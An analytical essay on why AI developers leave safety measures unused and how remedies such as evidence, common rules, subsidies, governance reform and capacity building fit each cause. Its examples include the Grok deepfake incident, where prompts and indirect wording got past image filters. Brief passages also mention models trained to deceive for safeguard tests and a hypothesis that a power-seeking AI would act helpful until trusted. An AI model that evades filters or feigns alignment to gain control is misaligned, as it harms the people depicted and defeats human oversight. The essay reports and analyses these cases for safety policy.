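# Matching remedies to the reasons AI developers leave safety measures unused

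## What stops a developer from using an available safety measure

AI developers are the companies that train and release large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A safety measure is a practice a developer could start using now to lower the risk from an AI system, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release or filtering harmful requests. Developers leave many of these measures unused or use them in name only, and both count as non-adoption. People who want to change that can gather evidence, broker an agreement between companies, pass a law, pay for part of the work, change who decides inside the company, or train its staff. Which of these remedies might work depends on why the developer did not adopt the measure.

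The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them. The document came out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, developers and officials in Singapore, and its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries include employees of leading developers. Their claim that "many" incidents were preventable is an expert judgment, not a count. It still carries weight because they were writing a research agenda and had every reason to stress what research could add.

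### What counts as available

The clearest recent case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that a new Grok feature could turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million most likely contained sexualized imagery of women. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account containing the phrase "lapses in safeguards".

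The missing measure was a filter that refuses such requests, and xAI's first attempt at one was poor. After X announced new limits, Reuters reporters tried 55 prompts and got sexualized images from 45 of them. Five days later they got them from 29 of 43, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Later filters seem to have done better. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers told WIRED "undress" images of real people had become less common, though users still got around the filters with indirect wording. xAI's improvement of the product within months is good evidence that a useful filter was feasible, though xAI clearly could not have deployed one immediately.

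Developers rarely run that experiment on themselves. A more practical test is whether a comparable company already uses the measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers, reports that five of the nine have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it will do about them. Only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblower policy, though neither document requires a scientific breakthrough.

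*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, but a company that adopted the best practice of any peer on each criterion would score 54 percent. The gap was widest for governance (a median of 20 percent against a possible 75 percent), and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, a long-established function in other industries. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

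Comparing a developer with its peers can miss an available measure when the whole industry neglects it. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models it assessed. Such a trial is a controlled experiment on how far an AI system increases people's ability to cause real harm. Controlled experiments are well established, so it makes sense to count this measure as available even though no peer sets an example. A reliable way to control systems far more capable than people does not count, because nobody has one.

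A developer can also adopt a safety measure in name only. In February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability, which under the company's own framework should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that OpenAI announced these safeguards at the front of its safety report but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI defended itself by citing the framework's wording. The Midas Project is a watchdog arguing a case, but readers can easily check the concession in OpenAI's report.

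### Five causes and their usual remedies

Some developers leave a safety measure unused because their leaders think the harm it guards against is remote or imaginary. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that the leaders of Mistral, the French company that came last in the index, consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI and at times dismiss them. The reviewers based this on public statements, and the leaders' private beliefs may differ. The usual remedy for disbelief is evidence and persuasion. Doubt about whether the measure works is a variant of the same cause.

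A developer may also believe in the danger but skip a precaution because its competitors will not take it. This race pressure is the loss to rivals that the developer expects if it takes the precaution and they do not. Companies have partly acknowledged the motive. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Economists have begun to model the problem. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on firms racing toward very capable AI. The usual remedy covers rivals too, through either a voluntary agreement, which is a shared promise that no court or regulator enforces, or a mandate, which is a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it. A limit that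 binds every competitor at once is called a common rule.

A developer may leave a safety measure unused because of the safety tax, which is the money, computing power, speed or product quality it gives up by using the measure. This obstacle would remain even if the developer had no rivals. A test before release takes time, and a filter uses computing power on every request and now and then refuses a harmless one. Because these losses are measured in different units, one way to add them up, which the AI safety group Redwood Research has used, is to express them all as lost speed. A measure might, for example, be equivalent to slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20 percent. The standard remedies are subsidies and methods with a lower safety tax.

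Sometimes the people who want a safety measure lack the authority to adopt it. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body within Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of the executives. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on whether they provide for a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was zero. This evidence shows that an executive could overrule a safety team on a particular measure, but not that one has. Reformers usually propose giving the safety team authority over releases, adding internal audit and protecting staff who report problems.

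Critics of the industry are more likely to overlook inexperience than any other cause. A new developer may want a safety measure and have the money for it but employ nobody who can build it. The remedy is capacity building through training, shared tools and help from outside testers. But it is hard for outsiders to tell why a developer lacks a skill. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits inexperience and disbelief equally well, since a company that sees no danger does not hire people to deal with it. The choice of remedy depends on the binding cause, which is the one whose removal would change the developer's decision if everything else stayed the same.

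### A simple adoption condition

An inequality makes it easier to see why the remedies are not interchangeable. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, not a published model, and the numbers in the worked example are invented. A developer adopts a measure if

p·e·L > c + r(1 − q)

The left side is what the developer expects to save by using the measure. p is the decision-maker's estimate of the chance of the harm, e is the share of the harm that the measure removes, and L is the developer's loss if the harm happened. The right side is the burden of using the measure. c is the measure's cost, or the safety tax in dollars, r is what the developer would lose to rivals if it acted alone, and q is the share of rivals that the same obligation also binds. Race pressure falls from the full r when q = 0 to zero when q = 1.

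A two-week delay adds to both c and r. The two weeks of lost revenue belong in c, because a company with no competitors would lose that revenue too. Customers who leave for a rival that launched on time count toward r.

Someone who wants the measure must also have the authority to order it, and the staff must be able to carry it out. If either condition is not met, no saving can make up for it.

| Cause | Usual remedy | What the remedy changes |
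|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Evidence and persuasion | Raises p, or e if the doubt concerns the measure |
| Race pressure | Voluntary agreement, mandate or other common rule | Raises q |
| Cost | Cheaper methods, subsidies | Lowers c |
| Weak safety team | Company reform | Gives authority to someone who wants the measure |
| Inexperience | Capacity building | Makes the staff able to carry it out |

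Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contains the closest published model to the inequality. In that model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, its "safety budget", and picks the measures that add the most safety within that limit. An outsider can either invent techniques that sacrifice less usefulness for the same safety or enlarge the budget. The inequality breaks that budget into parts. A developer may have a small budget because it is skeptical or because it fears its competitors, and these reasons need different remedies.

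Suppose the decision-maker puts the chance of a harm at 2 percent, and the harm would cost the developer $10 billion. A safety measure would halve the risk and cost $30 million. Adopting it alone would also lose the developer $150 million to rivals, none of which is under the same obligation. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the total cost of $180 million, so the developer refuses the measure.

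Making the measure free would not change the developer's decision, because the remaining $150 million still exceeds $100 million. A funder would have to cover the $30 million cost and pay the developer more than $50 million in addition. Binding rivals through an agreement or a law works if it covers a little over 53 percent of them, because the burden drops below $100 million once 150 × (1 − q) is less than 70. Persuasion also works if it raises the decision-maker's p above 3.6 percent. That shift is small for a quantity nobody can measure well, so one good piece of evidence might produce it and an uneventful year might reverse it.

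A remedy that fails alone can still help another one work. For example, making the safety measure free reduces the share of rivals that a rule has to cover from 53 percent to 33 percent.

Company reform can instead change who makes the decision. Suppose the head of safety puts p at 5 percent. By her estimate, the measure would save $250 million for the same $180 million, so she would order it and the chief executive would not. Giving her the decision would get the measure ordered without changing the company's costs or competitors. But the company still couldn't use the measure if nobody on the staff could build it.

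The result depends heavily on L. No remedy in the table raises L, though a mandate adds a penalty for refusal, which also favors adopting the measure. Ten billion dollars is a generous figure for L. SpaceX told potential investors in May 2026 that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, according to International Business Times UK. If L were $530 million and nothing else changed, the expected saving would fall to $5.3 million, less than the $30 million cost. Binding every rival would then fail too, unless p also rose above 11 percent. The true L may well be higher than $530 million, because legal liabilities leave out lost customers. Penalties can be far smaller than that. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. One such fine would do little to close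 an $80 million shortfall.

### What the condition leaves out

The biggest omission from L is harm to outsiders, because L includes only what the developer itself loses through lawsuits, fines and lost business. The harm to the women in Grok's images enters L only if a court, a regulator or a customer makes the developer bear a loss for it. Suppose the harm in the worked example would cost other people a further $40 billion. The measure would then prevent 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $500 million, of expected harm for $30 million. The $150 million in lost business is mostly not a cost to society, since that business moves to a rival. The developer still refuses, because the measure would cost it more than it expects to save. A refusal is therefore no evidence that a measure is not worth having. The mismatch grows for the worst harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however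 many people it hurts.

The term r(1 − q) is also crude because it treats rivals as interchangeable. A rule that binds five small companies but not the market leader may do almost nothing to prevent the loss of customers. In some industries, r is close to zero. In 2019, OpenAI gave the example of the European rules that forced electronics makers to stop using lead solder. One maker's failure to comply would not have hurt the others much, so the possibility of cheating did little to discourage them from complying.

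For some developers, r reflects more than money. Redwood Research describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the outsider's fears but hurries because it thinks a competitor catching up would be disastrous. Evidence that AI is dangerous raises p for such a company. It may also raise r if the company concludes that the competitor's system would be dangerous too, in which case persuasion raises both sides of the inequality.

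Developers also don't always weigh a measure's burden against the harm it prevents. Redwood Research argues that a company under pressure from regulators, employees or the public will aim to satisfy those people, who may have their own ideas about what is safe. Whether outsiders can understand a request and check the result may then matter more than how burdensome it is. That leaves room for paper compliance, in which a developer wins approval with little effort by meeting the wording of a requirement, with almost no reduction in the risk it addresses.

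## Finding the cause that has to change

From the outside, the five causes look much alike, because each of them leaves a safety measure unused. Someone choosing a remedy needs to know which one is binding. The way to find out is to remove the causes one at a time, first as a thought experiment and then by looking for real events that came close to removing one of them. In order:

1. Name one safety measure, one developer, and the person or body that decides.
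2. List the causes that could explain the refusal.
3. For each cause, ask what the developer would do if that cause alone disappeared.
4. For each cause, name an observation that would count against it, and look for that observation.
5. Pick the cause whose removal changes the decision.

### The steps applied to one measure

Google DeepMind, for example, had not published a whistleblower policy when the Future of Life Institute compiled its index, while Anthropic and OpenAI had. Outsiders don't know why Google DeepMind hadn't, so the reasons discussed here are hypotheses.

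The unused measure needs an exact description. If a company has internal rules for whistleblowers but keeps them private, the unused measure is publication, and the company's reasons for secrecy may differ from another company's reasons for having no rules. It also matters who makes the decision. At Google DeepMind, it might be the company's own leaders or lawyers at Alphabet, its parent company, and if the lawyers decide, convincing the leaders will do little good. Different people may also decide on different measures. A product team may set how strict a filter is, while the chief executive decides whether to delay a release. A verdict on a whole company, such as "they only care about winning", is therefore rarely precise enough to guide the choice of remedy.

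Race pressure is a poor explanation for Google DeepMind's refusal to publish its whistleblower policy. Few customers choose a chatbot by its maker's whistleblower policy, and two close rivals have already published theirs. Inexperience is also a poor explanation, because Google DeepMind could copy from either document. Cost looks like a weak explanation too, if it means the expense of writing a few pages. But a dismissed employee who sues could cite a published promise in court, and a company's lawyers may consider that a serious cost. It's therefore worth asking what the decision-maker counts as a cost before ruling this explanation out.

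A developer may not have published a policy because its decision-makers doubt that publishing does any good, because they fear the legal exposure, or because the people who want a published policy lack the authority to order one. It would help a lot to know whether the safety staff have ever asked for publication. If they haven't, giving them more authority would probably change nothing. If they asked and the lawyers refused, the next step is to find out what the lawyers feared.

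The same questions work for other measures:

| Cause | What to imagine | An observation that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | The decision-maker accepts the safety team's view of the danger and of the measure | The developer already pays for other expensive measures against the same harm |
| Race pressure | Every rival adopts the measure on the same day | The measure stays unused after the main rivals adopt it, or in a product with no close rival |
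| Cost | The measure takes no money, computing power, speed or quality | The measure stays unused after it becomes almost free |
| Weak safety team | The head of safety can order the measure | The head of safety has that power already, or has never wanted the measure |
| Inexperience | A team that can build the measure joins tomorrow | The developer used the measure on an earlier model and then stopped |

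None of these observations is conclusive. A developer that stopped running a test may have lost the people who ran it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, so doubts about the model's abilities are unlikely to explain the dispute over its safeguards, but OpenAI may still have doubted that the safeguards were necessary. If a measure stays unused after it becomes almost free, cost may still have been a real obstacle earlier, though not the only one.

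The procedure requires evidence against each cause because evidence in favor is too easy to find. For example, xAI's apparent lack of a safety team fits both disbelief in the danger and inexperience, and more facts like it would not show which is the cause. An offer of free expert help might, because a developer that wants the measure but can't build it has much more reason to accept than one that sees no danger.

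Sometimes more than one cause passes the test. In the earlier worked example, either binding the rivals or persuading the decision-maker would have reversed the refusal on its own, so the choice depends on which is easier to do. In other cases, no single cause passes. If a developer doesn't want a measure and employs nobody who could build it, removing only one of those obstacles changes nothing, so the remedy has to address both.

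### Three kinds of rule-breaking company

The idea of fitting the response to the reason is old in the study of business regulation. Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984) described three pictures of a company that breaks a rule. The company may be an "amoral calculator", which breaks the rule whenever the profit exceeds the expected penalty. The regulator should then act like a policeman, inspecting often and punishing hard. Or the company may be a "political citizen", which normally obeys the law but thinks this particular rule unreasonable. The regulator should then act more like a politician, arguing for the rule but giving way where the company has a point. Finally, the company may be incompetent, with managers who mean to comply but fail to train or supervise their staff. The regulator should then act as a consultant.

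Two of these types apply easily to AI developers. Principled disagreement is close to disbelief, and incompetence is close to inexperience. Calculation is less useful because it covers both cost and race pressure. A weak safety team fits none of the three types well, because the problem is that people inside the company want different things. Kagan and Scholz also assumed there was a rule to break, but many AI safety measures are voluntary, so the policeman would often have nothing to enforce.

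Kagan and Scholz built their types from in-depth interviews with regulators and businesses and acknowledged that their sample was not systematic, so their work is better at suggesting hypotheses than at showing how common each type is. It also became part of a lasting dispute. Pearce and Tombs (1990), in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, attacked the view that corporations are political citizens who sometimes err and that their offenses should therefore be regulated differently from other lawbreaking. The criticism matters to reformers because a company has an obvious interest in passing for well-meaning or confused to avoid a fine.

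Unlike Kagan and Scholz's approach, the procedure above sorts decisions instead of companies. The same developer might skip a test because it calculated that the test wasn't worth running, and build a faulty filter because nobody on its staff had built one before.

### Binding constraints in economics

The habit of looking for a single cause comes from development economics. By the early 2000s many poor countries had carried out a standard list of market reforms, and the results varied greatly. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued in *Growth Diagnostics* that governments have limited political capital and waste it by working through a long list, so they should find whatever is holding growth back most and deal with that.

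Their reasoning starts from an equation for how a country's welfare responds to a change in one distortion, such as a tariff or a tax on investment:

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here u is the average person's welfare, τⱼ is the size of distortion j, and λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking that distortion slightly, ignoring its effect on everything else. The sum adds up the side effects. In it, μᵢˢ and μᵢᵖ are the values that society and private businesses place on a little more of activity i, and changing one distortion can widen or narrow the gap between them elsewhere in the economy. For example, cutting a tariff on imported parts brings a direct gain, but it also makes a protected industry that uses those parts more profitable than it should be. If the protection does enough damage, the tariff cut leaves the country worse off.

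Hausmann and his coauthors thought that nobody could predict most of these side effects. Removing every distortion at once would avoid the problem, but no government knows them all or could remove them all. So they recommended the reforms with the largest direct gain (λ), reasoning that side effects are less likely to cancel out a large gain.

The largest distortion does not always have the largest λ. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may still gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if it already has more savings than worthwhile projects to spend them on. Similarly, a funder may achieve little by paying for the most expensive item in a developer's safety budget without first checking whether the expense is what stops the developer from adopting it.

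Brazil and El Salvador show how the diagnosis works. Both had reformed a good deal, grown slowly, and saved and invested little, so a shortage of savings could plausibly explain the slow growth in both. Hausmann and colleagues reasoned that if savings were the obstacle, people would be paying a high price for them. In Brazil they were, with overnight interest rates above 30 percent after inflation, and the country had foreign debts of 460 percent of its exports in 1998. In El Salvador, interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and banks had so much spare money that they were lending it to businesses in neighboring countries.

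El Salvador also provided something close to an experiment. Salvadorans working abroad began sending home far more money, which should have set off an investment boom if a lack of savings had been holding investment back. Instead, domestic saving fell by almost as much as remittances rose, and total investment barely changed. Step 4 requires this kind of observation, in which an outside event loosens the suspected constraint and we can see whether the outcome changes.

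Schooling showed a similar contrast. Workers in both countries had few years of education. An extra year raised earnings in Brazil by about as much as anywhere in Latin America, but in El Salvador it raised them by less than the regional average. Education was scarce in El Salvador, but employers there weren't paying much extra for it.

Harvard's Growth Lab, which uses the method in its field projects, turns this into the rule of thumb that the binding constraint is usually scarce and therefore expensive. The rule works fairly well for inexperience. A developer that wants a safety measure but lacks the skills for it should be advertising jobs, paying well to fill them and bringing in outside testers. If it has no safety team and isn't trying to hire one, a shortage of skills is probably not the obstacle. Similarly, a developer that finds a test too expensive should be keen on a cheaper version,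 and one that ignores the cheaper version probably has another reason for not running the test.

A correct diagnosis can also go out of date. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and his coauthors concluded that weak institutions had not mattered much at first but became more of a constraint as the economy grew. An AI start-up's reasons for not using a safety measure could change in a similar way. At first it might lack the staff. Once it has hired them and has customers, it might hesitate for fear of losing those customers to rivals.

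Some users of growth diagnostics have criticized it. A blog post from the Inter-American Development Bank objects that the method seldom produces priorities in practice, because almost any problem can look like a major constraint in some context. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani partly answer this by arguing that a constraint is binding only in comparison with the others, so an analyst who examines just one will learn little. But comparison doesn't always settle the matter. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, including Hausmann, report after more than a decade of practice that a shortage of finance is often hard to disprove.

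Race pressure is likely to cause the same trouble with AI developers, because they always have rivals and fear of a rival can be made to explain nearly any refusal to use a safety measure. Someone who suspects race pressure should therefore say in advance what evidence would count against it, such as a developer leaving a measure out of a product that has no serious competitor.

### Does fitting the remedy to the cause work?

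No one has tested this on AI companies. The best evidence comes from health care, where researchers have spent decades trying to get doctors and nurses to follow guidelines. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (Baker et al., 2015), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 32 trials in which researchers first investigated why staff were not following recommended practice and then designed a program around those reasons. Each trial randomly assigned whole groups, such as clinics or hospitals, to the tailored program or to a comparison group.

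Baker's team could combine data from 15 of the trials. In these, the tailored programs multiplied the odds that a patient received the recommended care by 1.56, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.27 to 1.93. That is equivalent to an increase from 60 patients in 100 to about 70, or from 20 in 100 to about 28. Effects in the other 17 trials ranged from none to moderate. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate and described the effect as variable and small to moderate.

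The programs did respectably, but that doesn't show that diagnosing the causes made them work. Of the 15 comparison groups, seven received nothing and seven received only guidelines or educational material. The tailored programs often included personal visits, group teaching or feedback on performance, which might have improved care even if nobody had asked about causes. A fair test would compare a tailored program with an equally intensive one that ignored the causes, and Baker and colleagues say they can't tell from their review which would do better.

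Other details in the review weaken the case for diagnosis a little further. In 12 of the 32 trials, the researchers gave no clear reason why their program suited the causes they had identified. The trials also measured only whether care had improved, not whether the programs had overcome those causes. In an earlier version of the review, the team found that more rigorous investigation of causes did not lead to bigger improvements. They admitted that rigor was hard to judge, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a long study of a developer's motives will be worth the effort.

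*Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention to improve the management of overweight and obesity* reports that a tailored program failed to improve how English general practices followed a guideline, despite a detailed investigation of the causes beforehand. According to the paper, choosing the most important of the many causes found was a particular problem. *Tailoring interventions to implement recommendations for the treatment of elderly patients with depression*, from a related Norwegian project, reports that the team found 352 factors affecting just six recommendations and narrowed them to 99 it wanted to address. A list that long isn't much help to anyone with a limited budget. The one-cause-removed test is stricter because it excludes any factor whose removal wouldn't change the decision, even if everyone agrees that the factor matters.

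After finding the cause, someone still has to pick a remedy that acts on it. In *Choosing implementation strategies to address contextual barriers*, Waltz, Powell and colleagues (2019) studied how far experts agree on that choice. They gave 169 researchers and practitioners, most of them American, a standard list of 39 barriers to adopting a new practice and 73 strategies for overcoming them. For each barrier they considered, participants could pick up to seven strategies.

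About 26 people responded to each barrier, and together they named an average of 47 different strategies per barrier. For 21 of the 39 barriers, no strategy had majority support. These included doubts about the evidence and a lack of pressure from peers or competitors who hadn't adopted the practice yet. A majority did agree on one strategy for addressing the belief that the new practice cost too much.

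Some of this scatter comes from the study's design. Many of the strategies overlap, so two people with much the same idea could pick different items, and a one-sentence barrier can be read in different ways. "The cost is too high" might refer to a purchase price or to an hour of a nurse's time each day. Waltz and colleagues concluded that planners need to look more closely at the causes of each barrier. The study also measured opinion, so a popular strategy may still fail. But it shows that a match between cause and remedy that looks obvious to one expert may not look obvious to another, and this applies to the usual remedies for AI developers too.

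### From clinics to a handful of companies

The pooled figure of 1.56 has almost no bearing on AI developers. Of the 32 health care trials, 25 dealt with the knowledge, motivation or perceptions of individual professionals. Eight dealt with incentives and resources, and two with social, political or legal factors. The most common tools were educational materials, visits and group sessions. So the trials are mainly evidence about persuading and training people who disagree with a practice or haven't learned it. They offer very little evidence on race pressure, and none of the reported programs was a law or an agreement between competitors.

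There are also too few AI developers for that kind of research. The 15 pooled trials covered at least 7,990 health professionals, while the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. If researchers randomly assigned nine companies to treatment and control groups, they could learn little from the average result, especially when one or two companies may account for most of the danger that a particular measure addresses.

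With so few AI developers, a reformer can at least follow each decision closely and watch for events that, like the Salvadoran remittances, weaken one cause. For example, a competitor might adopt the measure, an outside group might release a free tool, or a company might give its head of safety a veto. What the developer does next is evidence about whether that cause was preventing adoption. The evidence will be messy, because a new law and a new rival model might arrive in the same month.

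AI companies can also learn which remedy follows from each diagnosis, and they have lawyers and lobbyists to act on that knowledge. If claiming to lack money brings a subsidy and claiming to lack expertise brings free training, some companies will make those claims whether or not they are true. Expensive actions, such as hiring a safety team or delaying a product, deserve more weight than explanations a company can give for free.

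The most useful lesson from the health care research is to check whether a remedy changed the cause before judging whether it changed the behavior, though most of the trials didn't do this. Suppose a foundation pays for a developer's safety tests and the developer still doesn't run them. If running the tests would still delay each release by two weeks, the safety tax remains, and the failure is weak evidence about whether that tax was the obstacle. If the delay is gone too, the foundation has good reason to stop paying and look at another cause. Before it spends the money, the foundation should write down which result it expects and by when.

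## Evidence and persuasion for developers who doubt the danger

When a developer leaves a safety measure unused because its leaders doubt the danger, the obvious remedy is to show them evidence that raises their estimate of the danger enough to make the measure seem worth its burden. Weaker evidence can change their minds a little without changing their decision. Even strong evidence will work only if they trust whoever supplies it.

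### How much evidence is enough

In the invented example used earlier, the decision-maker put the chance of a harm at 2 percent and would adopt the measure only above 3.6 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the strength of the evidence needed:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the harm is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 2 percent to 3.6 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which is fairly weak evidence. A leader who starts at 0.1 percent needs a ratio of about 37 to reach 3.6 percent. The same test result can therefore persuade a leader who starts at 2 percent while one who starts at 0.1 percent still refuses.

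Distrust of the testers greatly weakens their evidence. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 80 percent of the time if the harm is coming and 8 percent of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, which is enough to raise a developer's estimate of the probability of harm from 2 percent to about 17 percent. Now suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the testers would report an alarming result whatever they found. The probability of an alarming report is then 90 percent if the harm is coming and 54 percent if it isn't. The ratio drops to about 1.7, the estimate rises only to 3.3 percent, and the developer still refuses to use the safety measure.

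Even a perfect test would bring the estimate to only 3.9 percent if that distrust remained. Halving the distrust would bring it to 5.3 percent with the original test. So a funder may do better to pay for testers the developer respects than for a more elaborate test.

AI researchers seem to prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites this finding from interviews that Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in 2022. A rival company is poorly placed to persuade a developer, because it gains customers if the developer slows down.

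Good facts can sometimes persuade people whoever presents them. In earlier experiments, conversations in which an AI chatbot answered people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory lowered their belief. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* reports that this also happened when people thought the chatbot was a person, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a chatbot appearing politically neutral. The result may not carry over to executives, who have a larger financial stake in their beliefs than most conspiracy theorists do, but it suggests finding out what a particular leader doubts before preparing a reply.

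### What each kind of evidence can show

Capability tests are the quickest kind of evidence. A developer gives a model questions or tasks before release, compares its answers with those of experts, and repeats the test on the next model. A doubter can reasonably ask whether a model that answers well would help anyone do harm.

Laboratory demonstrations address a different doubt, about whether an AI system would ever deceive people or work against them. For example, researchers train a model to deceive and then check whether their safeguards catch it. This can show that a safeguard fails, which is useful to a developer that believes its safeguards work. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that the behavior would arise naturally, since the researchers trained the model to do it.

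Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in a July 2025 interview (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*) that an AI system that wanted power might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Until then, researchers would have no bad behavior to point to. The argument may be right, but it can't persuade a doubter by itself, because the doubter also expects the system to behave well. If both sides expect good behavior equally, observing it supports neither view over the other.

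Controlled trials with people come closest to answering the question that capability tests leave open. The largest public trial of this type is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks modeled on the production of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests.

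Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The AI models in the trial may still have helped. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. The team also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added that analysis because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Worried readers could still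 cite the top of the interval in response to skeptics who cite the main result.

Real incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss as artificial, but they come late, sometimes after people have been hurt. A developer can also blame an incident on a mistake it has since fixed. Grok's sexualized images left little doubt that the product could do harm, but they gave xAI almost no information about other dangers, such as help with weapons.

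### The grey zone

Karnofsky led the drafting of the safety framework that Anthropic published in February 2026. He expects a long period, which he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk from its models is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high either.

Karnofsky's example is Anthropic. In May 2025, the company activated stricter safeguards, aimed mainly at people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer make a strong enough case that this risk was low. More than nine months later, by his account, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, which Anthropic had supported.

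Anthropic (2026), announcing the new framework, described the same problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer use those tests to reassure anyone. But passing them didn't show that a novice using the model could do something dangerous. Finding out whether one could takes a long study, and developers release more powerful models before it ends. Hong's team finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and two new models came out in the last three weeks of the trial alone.

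Anthropic had hoped to use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act when its models reached a dangerous level. It concluded that its uncertainty had weakened its case outside the company. This is a serious setback for persuasion as a remedy. If a developer that worries about the danger and can study its own models closely can't tell whether they have reached that level, outside groups with less access will usually find it harder.

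An example in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, helps show why people can read the same evidence so differently. A die has a star on one side and possibly on three others. The evidence supports a chance of at least one in six of rolling a star, but it can't rule out a chance as high as four in six. CSET points out that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a decision-maker may need both figures.

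In the worked example, suppose the evidence supports a 1 percent chance of harm but can't rule out 10 percent. The measure is worth adopting if the chance of harm is above 3.6 percent, so a developer that wants proof of danger refuses it and one that wants proof of safety adopts it, even if they agree on every fact. More evidence of the same quality won't resolve their disagreement, so the useful argument is about which of them should have to prove their case.

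Measures that lose a developer little business to rivals avoid much of this problem. If the measure in the example still cost $30 million but lost the developer no business, it would be worth adopting at any estimate above 0.6 percent, so both developers would adopt it. Anthropic's behavior fits this pattern. It put the stricter safeguards in place on its own, at what it called reasonable cost, but in 2026 it gave up the implied promise to pause alone if future models became too dangerous. An advocate will probably find it easier to persuade a doubtful developer in the grey zone to add a filter than to pause.

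The grey zone can also affect the evidence a company produces. Under Anthropic's old framework, a judgment that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds could have forced the company to stop or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky has said that he felt great pressure to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Outsiders should therefore give a reassuring result less weight if an alarming one would have seriously harmed the company. One remedy is to let someone else run the test, and another is to make the first consequence of an alarming result milder than a pause.

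### Experiments in changing minds

Long discussion between informed people has changed few minds about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. Most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in prediction contests. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

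The median skeptic put in 80 hours and raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The median worried participant put in 31 hours and lowered their estimate from 25 percent to 20 percent. That drop was partly due to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention of policymakers and the public to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle.

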